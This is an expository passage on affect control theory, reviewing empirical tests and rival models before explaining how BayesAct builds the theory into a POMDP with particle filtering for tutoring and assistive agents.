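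Students who thought themselves poor speakers may instead have chosen the critic because they found the critic more perceptive, not to protect a sentiment, since the scale measured confidence in much the same skill that the raters were judging. An experiment could separate the two explanations by first convincing students that both raters were equally accurate. Robinson and colleagues report the direction of these results but not their size.

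Two later studies looked at how people behaved during a task. Schröder and Scholl (2009), in *Affective dynamics of leadership*, tested the theory on leaders in a computer-simulated business game. Leadership is a useful case because the theory's prediction is specific. In the American simulation described earlier, the boss's ideal act towards an employee is kind, fairly strong and slightly quiet, so forceful, cold leaders would count against the theory.

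Schröder, Netzel and colleagues (2013), in *Culture-constrained affective consistency of interpersonal behavior*, videotaped 60 pairs of people solving a problem. They divided each interaction into events and assigned each event a rating for how friendly, dominant and active the person's behaviour was. A computer model based on the theory then predicted how often each pattern of behaviour would occur and which patterns would follow one another. They report that the model predicted the data well, and they call the study the first test of the theory on nonverbal behaviour.

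This study avoids the objection about imagined events, and it covers all three dimensions. Robinson and colleagues concede in their review that earlier research had concentrated on evaluation and almost ignored power and activity. But a model can correctly predict frequencies and common sequences without predicting what a particular person will do next. Simple imitation, such as returning a smile, would also produce regular sequences. The theory's advantage over imitation should appear when roles are unequal, because it often predicts that the two people will then behave differently.

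In affect control theory, an employee's ideal act towards a boss is much less powerful than the boss's ideal reply. A 2018 model of occupational deference by the sociologist Robert Freeland and Jesse Hoey starts from this inequality. It uses the theory's equations and the sentiments attached to two occupations to calculate how each worker should act towards the other, and so who should defer. Repeating the calculation over many pairs ranks the occupations by status. The ranking is derived from the theory, so it becomes evidence only when researchers compare it with something measured separately, such as how workers in those jobs are treated.

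In fieldwork, Linda Francis observed two support groups, one for divorced people and one for the bereaved, whose members arrived feeling powerless and at fault. The group leaders built up members' identities as good and capable people and shifted responsibility for the event to the former partner, rather than working on the bad feelings directly. Later they encouraged members to forgive the partner, which further confirmed the new identity. This matches the theory's account of how people change the way they see an event, although an observer who knows the theory may be more likely to notice such moves.

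### Do people share the sentiments?

All these predictions start from average ratings. Researchers have justified averaging by attributing disagreement to noise or to raters who had not fully absorbed their culture. In a Duke University doctoral dissertation, *Explaining Variance in Affect Control Theory*, Curdy (2018) examined the Indiana ratings concept by concept. The amount of disagreement depended on the institution an identity belonged to and on how difficult the word was, even after Curdy controlled for raters' individual characteristics.

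If raters disagree about a difficult word because some of them barely know it, the culture may still share a sentiment about it, and the word's entry is just unreliable. Disagreement that follows institutions is more serious because raters may fall into opposing camps, like the admirers and critics of evangelists imagined earlier, and adding more raters would not resolve the disagreement.

Defenders can point to evidence that people in different cultures rate concepts far more similarly than chance would produce. Heise took the ratings he had recovered from Osgood's project and made an imaginary counterpart of each of the 17 cultures by shuffling values, so that the German "wine", for example, received the evaluation that Germans had given some other concept. The real cultures were more alike than the imaginary ones. Ratings of concepts such as mother, child, soldier and enemy also varied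 less between cultures than between concepts. A dictionary from the wrong culture would therefore still distinguish mothers from enemies, but it could easily be wrong about the smaller differences between everyday roles.

Smith-Lovin and William Douglass showed how much a subgroup's sentiments can change the theory's predictions. They studied a fairly liberal Unitarian church and a congregation of the Metropolitan Community Church, a denomination founded to serve gay people. Members of both rated 30 identities and 30 behaviours. The groups largely agreed about the behaviours but differed sharply over gay and religious identities, and the Unitarians rated gay identities as much worse and weaker than the gay church's members did. Interact predicted warm interactions between gay people and their congregation when it used the gay church's ratings, but unhappy ones when it used the Unitarians'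 ratings.

The researchers then wrote 60 descriptions of events. Interact supplied the behaviour in 20 of them from the gay church's ratings and in another 20 from the Unitarian ratings, and the remaining 20 had behaviours chosen at random. Seven members of the gay church judged how likely each event was. Robinson and colleagues report that these judges found the events based on their own group's sentiments significantly more likely than those based on the Unitarians'. Seven judges from one congregation are a small sample, but the test is well designed because the two sets of predictions differed only in whose ratings were used. It also suggests an efficient way to adapt a dictionary to a subgroup, by measuring the contested identities again and keeping the general ratings of behaviours.

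Predictions based on older data also require that people's feelings and the way they form impressions change slowly. Simulations of American life, for example, have combined ratings from 2003 with equations that Smith-Lovin published in 1987. Slow change is plausible for feelings about mothers and doctors, but much less so for contested identities. The ratings of gay people that members of the two churches gave around 1990 could well be different today.

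### Which part of a strange event do people revise?

When an event causes too much deflection to repair, the theory predicts that people will redefine the event in the way that best restores their sentiments. A well-known experiment instead supported a rival "dynamic behaviour" hypothesis, that people prefer to reinterpret the act and leave the identities alone. Curdy repeated the experiment with a more robust design and again found support for the rival hypothesis, along with partial support for the theory's prediction. Curdy also found that people relied on what an identity implies about institutions. If a nurse abandons a patient, the hospital setting makes it hard to doubt that the nurse is a nurse, however large the deflection.

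The theory may therefore be better at predicting that people will revise their view of an event than at predicting which part they will revise. Its formula treats the actor, the act and the object alike, but people seem to find some of these easier to change than others.

### The knowledge that three numbers omit

In *Friend or Foe*, Joseph and Morgan (2021) examined the missing institutional knowledge directly by studying how people decide what to call someone in a social situation. For example, someone being assisted by a doctor could be a patient or a cousin. The two words evoke similar feelings, so sentiment hardly helps people choose between them, but anyone who knows what doctors do will judge "patient" more likely.

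Interact's usual remedy is to filter identities by institution and then compare sentiments. Joseph and Morgan argue that this order can give the wrong answer. If a doctor *punches* somebody, and the choices are a patient and a trespasser, a medical filter would leave only the patient, even though doctors acting as doctors do not punch patients. To identify the person punched, people need to weigh institution and sentiment together.

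Joseph and Morgan recruited 78 Americans online and gave them 40 questions, each with two possible answers. Some questions included a first name that suggested an age and a sex, such as "You see Ethel attacking an enemy, is Ethel a bully or a grandmother?" Others gave the actor a role, such as doctor or soccer coach. Control questions called the actor only "someone". The researchers compared the percentage of people who chose each answer with the percentage that each model predicted.

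To turn deflection into a percentage, they used a standard formula for choices. If answers *a* and *b* would produce deflections D_a and D_b, the predicted share choosing *a* is:

P(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(D_a − D_b))

Equal deflections give an even split, and an advantage of 3 points gives *a* about 95 per cent. The competing model came from the psychologists Jonathan Freeman and Nalini Ambady. In it, cues activate or suppress labels in a network of associations, so that "Ethel" activates "grandmother". Joseph and Morgan tested one version with strengths they had set by hand and another with strengths estimated from the answers. The mean absolute errors, in percentage points, were:

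| Questions | Affect control theory | Associations, set by hand | Associations, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24.3 | 33.4 | 23.0 |
| No name or role to go on | 11.9 | 29.3 | 24.2 |
| A name or related role, with little difference in sentiment | 50.6 | 14.5 | 18.0 |

Affect control theory predicted well when sentiment was the only clue. Its predictions used sentiment values and equations that Heise published in 2007, which suggests that feelings about bullies and grandmothers had changed little by the time of the study. When an association mattered, the predictions were worse than a constant guess of 50 per cent, which can never be wrong by more than 50 points. Small differences in deflection had produced confident predictions of the wrong answer.

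Joseph and Morgan's own model, Latent Cognitive Social Spaces, extends deflection to cover three kinds of mismatch:

total = w₁ × sentiment + w₂ × traits + w₃ × associations

The first term is ordinary deflection. The second is high when a label does not fit a person's apparent age or sex, and the third is high when two roles do not usually go together. For a doctor, the mismatch between roles is 0 with a patient, 2 with a paramedic, and 4 with a cousin or a trespasser. The model's average error was 10.9 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.2 to 14.2), less than half the error of affect control theory or of either network model.

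Several features of the study exaggerate the new model's advantage. The researchers estimated its weights from the same answers it then had to predict, and did not test it on new questions. They also set the mismatch scores for roles by hand. Many of the questions deliberately paired an answer favoured by affect control theory with one favoured by associations. This is a good way to expose the theory's weakness, but it makes the theory's average error higher than in a random sample of situations. The formula used raw deflection when testing the theory, while the new model included a fitted weight for deflection. Some of the improvement may come from that weight alone.

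The combined model was also no clear improvement where both kinds of clue were present. For example, it mispredicted whether people would say that a soccer coach hurts a soccer player or a goon, which respondents seemed to decide mostly by sentiment. The study makes a strong case that people use both feelings and institutional knowledge, and it offers a way to put the two on one scale, but it does not explain when one outweighs the other. Joseph and Morgan left testing BayesAct to later research.

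### Identity control theory

The closest rival is identity control theory, which the sociologist Peter Burke also based on the idea of a thermostat. It holds that people compare how others seem to see them with their own idea of who they are, and act to reduce any difference. Burke measures what an identity means to the individual in a particular area of life, whereas Heise measures what it means in the culture. People in Burke's theory protect mainly their own identity, while those in Heise's protect everyone's identity and the meaning of the act.

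Both theories predict that people will try to confirm their identities, so ordinary behaviour rarely separates them. Robinson and colleagues point to emotions as the better test:

| What happens | Affect control theory predicts | Identity control theory predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Others confirm a good identity | pleasant emotion | pleasant emotion |
| Others treat someone with a good identity badly | unpleasant emotion | unpleasant emotion |
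| Others treat someone with a good identity even better than it warrants | especially pleasant emotion | unpleasant emotion |
| Others confirm a bad identity | unpleasant emotion | pleasant emotion |

Most identities are good, and most disturbances make people look worse, so research usually covers the cases in the first two rows. The experiment with the two raters covered the fourth row, and its students with low self-esteem felt bad when a rater confirmed their view of themselves, as affect control theory predicts.

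Studies of the case in the third row have produced conflicting results. Jan Stets found that people who received more than they had earned felt better, which favours affect control theory. But when Burke and Michael Harrod surveyed couples in the first years of marriage, they found that people whose spouses rated them more highly than they rated themselves reported more negative emotions. The difference in duration could matter, since an unexpected reward is soon over, but someone whose spouse thinks too highly of them lives with that every day.

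The conflict may also come from measuring emotion and deflection together. Affect control theory treats them as separate, so someone who has extraordinary luck can be elated and still find the event unreal or stressful. A questionnaire about mood could easily mix the two. Robinson and colleagues suggest physiological measures as one way to separate them. Signs of stress in people who receive too much praise would support affect control theory if those people also report pleasure, and Burke if they report displeasure.

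The theories also differ over whose identity people protect, which researchers could test by observing behaviour. Suppose a meeting leaves one person's standing intact but makes a colleague look foolish. Affect control theory predicts that the first person will try to restore the colleague's image, even with nothing to gain. Under a theory in which people mainly protect their own identity, that person would have much less reason to do so.

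## How does BayesAct turn the theory into a decision process?

In the tests described so far, as in the program Interact, a user enters the identities of the people involved, and the model treats them as known and fixed. When a tutoring program starts working with a new student, nobody supplies the student's identity. The student may be a shy beginner or a bored expert, and may behave more like one or the other from day to day.

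Interact also assumes that every act was observed correctly. If a speech recogniser transcribed a student's "great" as "hate", the program would calculate impressions from an insult that never happened, because it cannot represent the chance of a mistake. Its only objective is low deflection, which a tutor might achieve by exchanging pleasantries with a student for an hour without teaching any mathematics.

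Hoey and colleagues designed BayesAct to remove these limits. They put the theory's equations inside a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a general model for choosing actions over time without seeing the true state of the world. Engineers had already used POMDPs for robots, spoken-dialogue systems and tutoring software.

### A tutor without feelings

A tutor that ignores feelings altogether is the simplest way to see how a POMDP works. The model has these parts:

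- **States** describe everything that matters about the situation. For the tutor, the state x might be the student's skill, which is low, middle or high.
- **Actions** are what the tutor can do, such as setting an easy or a hard exercise.
- **A transition model**, Pr(x′|x, a), gives the probability of moving from state x to state x′ after action a. A student may learn something from an exercise, or may not.
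- **Observations** are the evidence the tutor receives, such as a right or wrong answer. An observation model, Pr(ω|x), gives the probability of observation ω in each state.
- **Rewards** are numbers that score each outcome, for example by how skilled the student has become.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. "Partially observable" means that the tutor never sees the student's skill, only answers that depend on it. The tutor therefore works from a *belief state*, which assigns a probability to every possible state.

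For example, suppose the tutor considers the three skill levels equally likely and sets a question that students at these levels answer correctly 30, 70 and 90 per cent of the time. After a correct answer, the tutor multiplies each prior probability by the matching percentage and rescales the results to add up to one. The probabilities become 16 per cent for low skill, 37 for middle and 47 for high. After a wrong answer, they would have been 64, 27 and 9 per cent. Since the student may also have learned something in the meantime, the full update applies the transition model first:

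b′(x′) ∝ Pr(ω|x′) Σₓ Pr(x′|x, a) b(x)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and b(x) is the probability the tutor gave to state x before acting.

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every belief state. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. BayesAct's default discount factor is 0.9 per step, so a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

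Because policies depend on beliefs, an agent can benefit from acting just to find something out. The tutor may set a hard question mainly to learn how skilled the student is. In a technical report of June 2013, Hoey and colleagues note that the same reasoning applies to social life. An agent that is unsure who it is dealing with may do something that raises deflection for a while, because the other person's reaction will show who they are. An agent following the original theory would have no reason to do this.

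### Adding sentiments to the state

BayesAct expands the state to three parts, s = {F, T, X}:

| Part | What it contains | In the tutoring program |
|---|---|---|
| F | nine fundamental sentiments | how good, powerful and lively the tutor takes itself, the latest behaviour and the student to be |
| T | nine transient impressions | how the tutor, the behaviour and the student seem after recent events |
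| X | everything else | the student's skill, the difficulty of the exercises and whose turn it is |

Hoey and colleagues call the machine the *agent* and the human the *client*. The original equations refer to an actor and an object, and whichever party is acting is the actor. BayesAct therefore records in X whose turn it is, and swaps the actor's and object's rows of the equations when the client acts. This assumes that the two parties take turns. The scheme can handle interruptions, but Hoey and colleagues leave simultaneous action to later work.

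All 18 sentiments are the agent's own. F's three numbers for the student describe how the tutor sees the student, which can differ from how the student sees themselves. If the student swears at the tutor, the student's evaluation score in T falls below the one in F, as in the original theory.

In BayesAct, the agent instead holds a probability distribution over these numbers. For example, it can treat a student as equally likely to be friendly or hostile, then shift towards whichever fits the student's later behaviour. An average of the two possibilities would describe neither. The distribution can also represent mixed emotions, which a single point in EPA space cannot.

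### What to do and how to do it

An action in BayesAct has two parts. The *propositional action*, A, is what the agent does, such as setting a particular exercise. The *affective action*, B_a, is how the agent does it, expressed as an EPA profile. For example, a tutor can set the same exercise by saying "Do this exercise now!" or "here's an exercise you might try". The first is close to a command, with the profile [−0.1, 1.3, 1.6], and the second is closer to a suggestion, with the profile [1.8, 1.4, 0.8].

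These two profiles have nearly the same potency and differ mostly in evaluation, by 1.9 points. In the earlier example, that difference was enough to separate a professor who still seemed good from one who seemed close to neutral.

The agent chooses its manner as three numbers, which it must then express in words. Hoey and colleagues gave their tutoring program ready-made sentences and asked 37 people to match them to behaviours. The program then used the sentence whose numbers were closest to the ones it had chosen. "Great going! Here's another one" was matched to encouraging, at [3.38, 2.62, 1.93], and "Can we do this a little quicker now?" to hurrying, at [−0.74, 0.78, 1.07].

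What an agent does and how it does it are not fully independent. Hoey and colleagues point out that nobody can set a very hard problem in a way that seems accommodating. A designer has to rule out such combinations, because the three numbers for evaluation, potency and activity contain no information about exercises.

Observations also have two parts. The tutor sees which answer the student clicked and receives an EPA profile of what the student said. It treats this profile as the student's true behaviour plus random error, so it takes an odd remark as evidence of hostility but not as proof.

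### Updating the impressions

After each act, BayesAct predicts the new state in three stages:

Pr(s′|s, a, b_a) = Pr(f′|f, τ, x, b_a) × Pr(τ′|τ, f′, x) × Pr(x′|x, f′, τ′, a)

The lowercase letters stand for particular values of F, T and X, and primes mark values after the act. The first factor predicts the sentiments, including the behaviour itself. The second predicts the impressions, and the third predicts how the task progresses.

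The second factor is the simplest, because it comes straight from the impression-formation equations:

τ′ = H f′_b + c

Here f′_b is the profile of the act, and H and c depend on the earlier impressions and on whose turn it is. (The 2013 paper prints the last term with a minus sign in one passage and a plus sign in another; the plus sign is correct.) The equations have 29 terms for each of nine impressions, which makes 261 coefficients, many of them small.

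In this step, BayesAct treats the new impressions as fully determined by the act and the earlier impressions, although the equations fit even average ratings imperfectly. The agent's uncertainty about the act and the identities still makes the new impressions uncertain, but BayesAct leaves out the error in the equations themselves.

### Turning deflection into probability

The first factor needs a new idea, since the original theory has no probabilities. Hoey and colleagues assume that sentiments and impressions become less likely to occur together the further apart they are:

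φ(f′, τ′) ∝ exp[−(f′ − τ′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f′ − τ′)]

In this formula, Σ is a 9×9 matrix of variances and covariances, not a sum. If it has the values 1/wᵢ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the exponent is just the weighted deflection D with a minus sign, so

log φ = −D + constant

The 2013 paper omits this minus sign, and without it the most jarring events would be the most likely. The matrix can also represent patterns that the original weights cannot, such as a tendency for gaps in goodness and power to occur together.

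The exponential turns modest differences in deflection into large differences in probability. In the earlier example, the gap in the professor's goodness contributed almost nothing to deflection after a suggestion, 2.3 after a command, and 9.1 after yelling with the assumed profile. If only this gap is counted, a suggestion is about ten times as likely as a command and about 9,000 times as likely as yelling.

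These odds depend on α, the variance on the diagonal of Σ, which Hoey and colleagues set to 1 by default. With α at 10, a suggestion would be only 2.5 times as likely as yelling. Changing α does not change how the acts are ranked by likelihood, so evidence that people prefer acts with low deflection cannot show which value is right. Joseph and Morgan obtained overconfident predictions when they used raw deflection in a similar exponential formula, which is a reason for caution about the default.

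### Inertia

Deflection alone would let identities change far too easily. BayesAct adds a second penalty, ξ (xi), for moving away from what the agent believed before:

ξ = (f′ − ⟨f, b_a⟩)ᵀ Σ_f⁻¹ (f′ − ⟨f, b_a⟩)

The bracket ⟨f, b_a⟩ combines the agent's previous sentiments about the two identities with the manner it has chosen for its act. Σ_f contains a variance for each part. The variances for the identities, β_a² for the agent and β_c² for the client, are small, so identities tend to change little. The variance for the behaviour is zero when the agent acts, because the agent knows what it has chosen to do, and infinite when the client acts, because earlier behaviour does not constrain what the client does next.

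If ψ (psi) stands for the deflection penalty, ψ = (f′ − τ′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f′ − τ′), the complete prediction is:

Pr(f′|f, τ, x, b_a) ∝ exp(−ψ − ξ)

Adding two penalties in an exponent is the same as multiplying two probabilities. Here both probabilities are Gaussians, or bell curves, and the product of two Gaussians is another Gaussian. Its centre is a weighted average of the two centres, in which the narrower curve gets more weight.

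### One insult, worked by hand

Suppose the tutor rates the student as quite good, with an evaluation of 1.5 and a variance of 0.5. The student then says something nasty, which leaves an impression of −1.0. The deflection penalty, whose curve has a variance of 0.25 in this example, pulls the tutor's view of the student towards this impression.

The weight of each curve is its precision, which is one divided by its variance. That gives 2 for the earlier belief and 4 for the deflection term. The new mean and variance are:

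mean = (2 × 1.5 + 4 × (−1.0)) / (2 + 4) = −1/6, or about −0.17

variance = 1 / (2 + 4) = 1/6

(These are ordinary variances. Hoey and colleagues leave out the factor of ½ that usually appears in a Gaussian's exponent, which changes the width of the product but not its centre.)

One remark has moved the tutor's estimate of the student from quite good to almost neutral. The probability that the student is good, meaning an evaluation above zero, has dropped from 98 per cent to 34 per cent. The tutor now expects less friendliness from the student and will find a second insult less surprising. It also has less reason to be kind, because the theory derives appropriate behaviour from both the tutor's and the student's identities.

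How far one remark moves the tutor's view depends on how firmly the tutor held it:

| Variance of the earlier belief | Student's new evaluation | New variance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (the tutor barely knows the student) | −0.88 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | −0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.01 (the tutor is nearly certain) | 1.40 | 0.0096 |

In every row, the new variance is smaller than either original variance even though the two sources disagree, as always happens when Gaussians are multiplied. The agent becomes more certain of a compromise, although the student may be either nice and having a bad day or thoroughly hostile. BayesAct reduces this problem by tracking many sampled guesses about the state, so its belief can have several peaks, as a later section explains.

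How the agent explains a strange event depends on the size of the two βs relative to α. If the βs are relatively large, the agent revises its beliefs about who people are, whereas if they are small, it keeps those beliefs and accepts the deflection. Another parameter, the error in observed behaviour, lets the agent conclude that it misheard or misread the act.

The original theory has no such settings. With them, BayesAct can reproduce the preference people showed in the experiment for reinterpreting an act over changing identities, if it keeps identities firm and allows for a large error in the act. Its defaults lean this way (0.01 for both βs and 1.0 for the variance of the error), but Hoey and colleagues did not estimate these values from how people reinterpret events.

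### Recovering the original theory

The original theory is a special case of BayesAct. Suppose the agent is certain of both identities and never revises them, and all the weights are 1. The only unknown in f′ is then the profile of the act, b, and the deflection penalty reduces to the deflection in the earlier calculation of the best act, ψ = |Eb − g|² = D. The probability of an act is proportional to e^(−D), so the most likely act is the one with the lowest deflection, which is Heise's solution b*. In *Bayesian Affect Control Theory*, Hoey, Schröder and Alhothali therefore describe the original theory as a maximum likelihood solution, meaning that it gives only the peak of the distribution. The width of the distribution is also useful, because it indicates how many other acts would fit nearly as well.

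Hoey and colleagues also ran BayesAct alongside Interact, using the Indiana ratings and the American equations, and found a very close match for a range of identities. The experiments that support the original theory therefore also support BayesAct when identities are known and fixed. They provide much less support for what BayesAct adds, such as how quickly an agent should change its mind about someone.

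In their technical report, Hoey and colleagues call the original solution an approximation of their own, because it holds the identities constant while solving for the act. This simplifies the calculation, but it also constrains the agent. With no inertia, the agent could adjust nine unknowns to eliminate the nine differences that make up deflection, so it could always reach a deflection of zero. It would find an act that seems exactly as good, strong and lively in context as out of context, b = (I − H_b)⁻¹c_b, and then decide that both people are whatever they now seem to be. Identities would no longer constrain anyone. The inertia term prevents this, so the values of β matter as much as the deflection formula.

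### Goals besides low deflection

The reward has two parts:

R = R_x + R_s

R_x scores performance on the task, such as whether the student is making progress. R_s is −wD, where the designer chooses the weight w. The original theory corresponds to R_x = 0. Hoey and colleagues say that the relative weighting and exact form of the two parts need further investigation.

In the tutoring program, the task reward is −(x − 2)², where x is presumably the student's skill on a scale from 0 to 2. The reward is 0 for a student at the top level, −1 at the middle level and −4 at the bottom. The program subtracts the deflection from this reward, so w is 1. At each step, having the student at the top level rather than the middle therefore adds as much reward as lowering the deflection by one point.

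The theory doesn't justify this exchange rate, which can decide what the agent does. Suppose a sharp command would add 2.3 points of deflection once and move the student permanently from the middle level to the top. An agent that looks one step ahead compares a gain of 1 with a penalty of 2.3 and stays polite. An agent that plans over an unlimited horizon with a discount factor of 0.9 counts the gain at every step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and gives the command. The weight and the planning horizon therefore have to be judged together.

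The agent also uses deflection to predict the client's behaviour and to generate its own options, so setting w to zero would not remove deflection from its decisions. To generate options, the agent treats its own next behaviour as unknown, as it does the client's, and works out what someone with its identity would do. This gives a distribution over *normative actions*, the behaviours that the affect control principle prescribes given the agent's beliefs about both identities. The 2013 agent samples some of these actions, predicts the reward one step ahead for each, and picks the best. Planning further ahead requires a search through many possible futures, which a later section covers.

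BayesAct allows an agent to choose what to do and how to do it together, but in these first demonstrations the agent optimised only its manner. The tutor followed a simple rule for exercises, setting one at the student's estimated level 90 per cent of the time and one a level harder otherwise. A second program, which helps people with dementia to wash their hands, gave a prompt whenever the probability that the person knew what to do fell below 0.4.

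### How feelings affect the task

The last factor in the transition model, Pr(x′|x, f′, τ′, a), lets deflection influence the task itself. Hoey and colleagues suppose that a student learns more slowly when an interaction feels wrong. In the tutoring program, a student's skill normally stays the same with a probability of 90 per cent, and a student at the middle level is equally likely to move up or down. The program then multiplies the probabilities of staying and of moving down by D/2, and rescales all three. For a student at the middle level, this gives:

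| Deflection | Moves up | Stays | Moves down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 78% | 4% |
| 2 | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| 8 | 1% | 94% | 5% |

It is plausible that a tutor who stays in character helps a student learn, but the modelled effect is implausibly large, since a student whose tutor stayed perfectly in character would be certain to improve after every exercise. Hoey and colleagues also specified similar functions by hand for the handwashing program. In that model, a person who knows what to do is less likely to carry on when deflection is high, and a prompt may confuse them.

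Hoey and colleagues state in their technical report that the effect of deflection on a task depends on the application and needs separate study. Until someone measures that effect, better results for a well-mannered agent in a simulation partly reflect the assumption about deflection built into it. Only trials with people can show whether low deflection helps anyone learn mathematics or wash their hands.

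### What comes from data and what from the designer

The parts of the first BayesAct agents have very different standing:

| Part of the model | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Sentiments about identities and behaviours | surveys |
| Coefficients for forming impressions | surveys about described events |
| Profiles of the tutor's sentences | a survey of 37 people |
| How sharply deflection lowers probability (α) | set by hand, default 1.0 |
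| How easily identities change (β_a and β_c) | set by hand, default 0.01 |
| Error in observed behaviour | set by hand, default 1.0 |
| Task goals (R_x) | set by hand for each application |
| Weight between task goals and deflection | set by hand |
| Effect of deflection on the task | set by hand for each application |

The surveys cover how events feel, while the designer supplies nearly everything about the agent's goals and how much manners should matter. The survey data concern events between people, so using them for an agent assumes that the same equations hold when one party is a computer. Hoey and colleagues do not test this assumption. They rely on Shank's finding that people share sentiments about technological actors and see them as behaving socially. This finding supports giving machines an EPA profile, but does not show that a computer's insult leaves the same impression as a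 person's.

### A version without the weight

In 2019, Hoey and the sociologist Neil MacKinnon revised the model so that the balance between goals and sentiments no longer depends on a weight in the reward. Their paper, *Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit*, divides the agent's state into two levels. The *denotative* level holds facts and predictions, such as the positions on a chessboard or the bids in a negotiation. The *connotative* level holds sentiments in EPA space. A "somatic transform" maps every denotative state into that space.

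The balance between sentiments and factual predictions then depends on how uncertain each is, calculated as in the example of the insult. Suppose the sentiments have a variance of 1. If the factual predictions have a variance of 0.1, they receive 91 per cent of the weight. If a confusing situation raises their variance to 10, they receive only 9 per cent, and the agent relies mainly on what people in its position usually do.

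Hoey and MacKinnon expect such agents to cooperate when a social dilemma is unpredictable and to pursue their own interest when it is predictable. They cite experiments in which people relied more on fairness under uncertainty and contributed more to a common pool when risks were hard to judge. This implies that an artificial agent will be less restrained by its culture's sentiments as it gets better at predicting people.

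The designer still has to choose numbers in the revised model. *Equality and Freedom as Uncertainty in Groups* (Hoey, 2021) lists three kinds of uncertainty that the two-level model needs: one for the facts, one for the sentiments and one for the link between them. Together, these three set or estimated values replace w.

The revised model also keeps explicit labels for identities, which can hold some of the institutional knowledge that EPA profiles lack. In Hoey's example, someone who meets a doctor expects her to do something good and powerful, but what that means depends on the setting. In a courtroom she might testify honestly and with authority, and as a hockey coach she might be fair and caring. Hoey adds that the expectation may be wrong, because at the rink she may be acting in a completely different identity.

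## How does an agent infer the identity of the person it meets?

A BayesAct agent infers a person's identity from how that person behaves. It starts with many guesses, uses each one to predict the next act, and gives more weight to the guesses whose predictions come close. The University of Waterloo hosts a recorded simulation in which a "salesman" meets a customer who is in fact a robber. The salesman starts with no information about the customer and needs about eight iterations to settle on something like "robber". A tutor who meets a student in the same way needs only two iterations.

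According to the page, this difference arises because a salesman and a robber are so unlike each other. The starting point probably matters too. In their main simulations, Hoey and colleagues start each agent's estimate of its partner at [0.4, 0.4, 0.5], the average of all identities in the dictionary. A student, at [1.5, 0.3, 0.8], is only 1.1 points from that average, so the tutor's estimate doesn't have to move far.

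### Why the belief has no simple formula

In the earlier insult example, the tutor's belief stayed a bell curve because the calculation treated the earlier impressions as known. In a real encounter, those impressions are uncertain too, and the impression-formation equations multiply them by the act. For a professor, for example, the weight on an act's kindness was about 0.80 towards a good student and 0.15 towards a bad person.

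An agent that does not know what kind of person it has met has to make a prediction with each of the two weights and every weight in between, then average the predictions. Each prediction is a bell curve, but the curves have different centres and widths, so their average can be lopsided or have several peaks. The next turn starts from this average and makes its shape more complicated.

Engineers usually track a hidden quantity with a Kalman filter, which works when every update turns one bell curve into another. Hoey and colleagues rule it out here, along with an extended version that replaces curved relationships with straight-line approximations. They use a *particle filter* instead, which represents the belief as a list of N concrete guesses:

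b(s) ∝ Σ wᵢ δ(s − sᵢ)

Each guess sᵢ is a complete state, with values for both identities, the current impressions and the task. Its weight is wᵢ, and δ means that the guess puts all its probability on a single point. The default is 300 guesses, but reproducing Interact's exact calculations takes about 10,000.

### One turn with the robber

Before the first turn, the salesman's program draws its guesses about the customer from a broad bell curve and weights them equally. Every turn then has five steps:

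1. **Act.** The program averages its guesses and chooses an act that suits the average state.
2. **Observe.** It receives an EPA profile of what the customer did, which may contain errors.
3. **Resample.** It draws N guesses from the old list, with replacement, in proportion to the weights from the previous turn. It copies good guesses several times and drops most poor ones.
4. **Predict.** It runs each guess through the transition model, which yields slightly changed identities, a predicted act and new impressions.
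5. **Reweight.** It gives each guess a new weight, equal to the probability of the observation if that guess were true.

If every guess is so far from the observed act that all the weights are zero, the program accepts the act as observed and samples again.

A simplified example with four guesses and one dimension shows the effect of the last step. Suppose the customer does something nasty, which the salesman observes as an evaluation of −1.5, with an error variance of 1. The weight of each guess is proportional to exp(−gap²/2), where the gap is the distance between the predicted and the observed act. The predicted acts are assumed values.

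| Guess about the customer's evaluation | Predicted act | Gap | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 3.1% |
| −1 | −0.7 | 0.8 | 40.7% |
| −2 | −1.6 | 0.1 | 55.7% |

After one act, the agent has eliminated almost all the friendly guesses, but it can barely tell a rude customer from a thoroughly bad one. Telling them apart takes more acts, and the other two dimensions help. Until then, the list can keep both possibilities as separate clusters, which a single bell curve could not do.

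The first step loses some of this advantage. For example, an agent that considers a stranger equally likely to be a friend or an enemy will choose an act that suits the average of the two, a neutral person it doesn't expect to meet.

### Why the guesses need random noise

Without correction, this procedure tends to get stuck. If 200 guesses were spread evenly over the whole EPA space, neighbours would be about 1.5 points apart, further than a professor is from a student, so probably none would be close to the true identity. Each turn, resampling copies whichever guess is nearest, until only copies of it remain. Since identities hardly change in the model, the copies stay where they are, and the agent becomes certain of an identity that was only the best of its first guesses.

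Hoey and colleagues prevent this with a standard remedy known as roughening. After resampling, the program adds a small random number to each of the three values of any unknown identity. The copies spread out, some land nearer the truth, and the next reweighting favours those. The random numbers lie between −σᵣ and σᵣ, where

σᵣ = N^(−1/3)

The exponent reflects the three dimensions of the search. With 50 guesses σᵣ is 0.27, and with 1,000 it is 0.10, because more guesses leave smaller gaps between them. The noise is purely a computational device and does not represent how people think. It also keeps the estimate from becoming perfectly precise, so Hoey and colleagues suggest reducing it as the agent learns.

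### How well the simulated agents learned

In the main simulations, two BayesAct agents knew their own identities but not each other's. Hoey and colleagues ran 20 trials, each with a pair of identities drawn at random from the dictionary, and repeated each trial ten times. The agents took turns acting for 50 steps. To imitate misunderstanding, the program added random errors to every act before the other agent observed it.

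The guesses usually came close to the true identities within about 15 steps. The next table shows the average final error, which is the squared distance between one agent's estimate of its partner and the partner's view of itself. The noise is the standard deviation of the errors added to each EPA value.

| Noise | 5 guesses | 50 guesses | 250 guesses | 1,000 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
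| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 1.0 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 2.0 | 9.5 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 5.0 | 19 | 6.9 | 4.4 | 3.2 |

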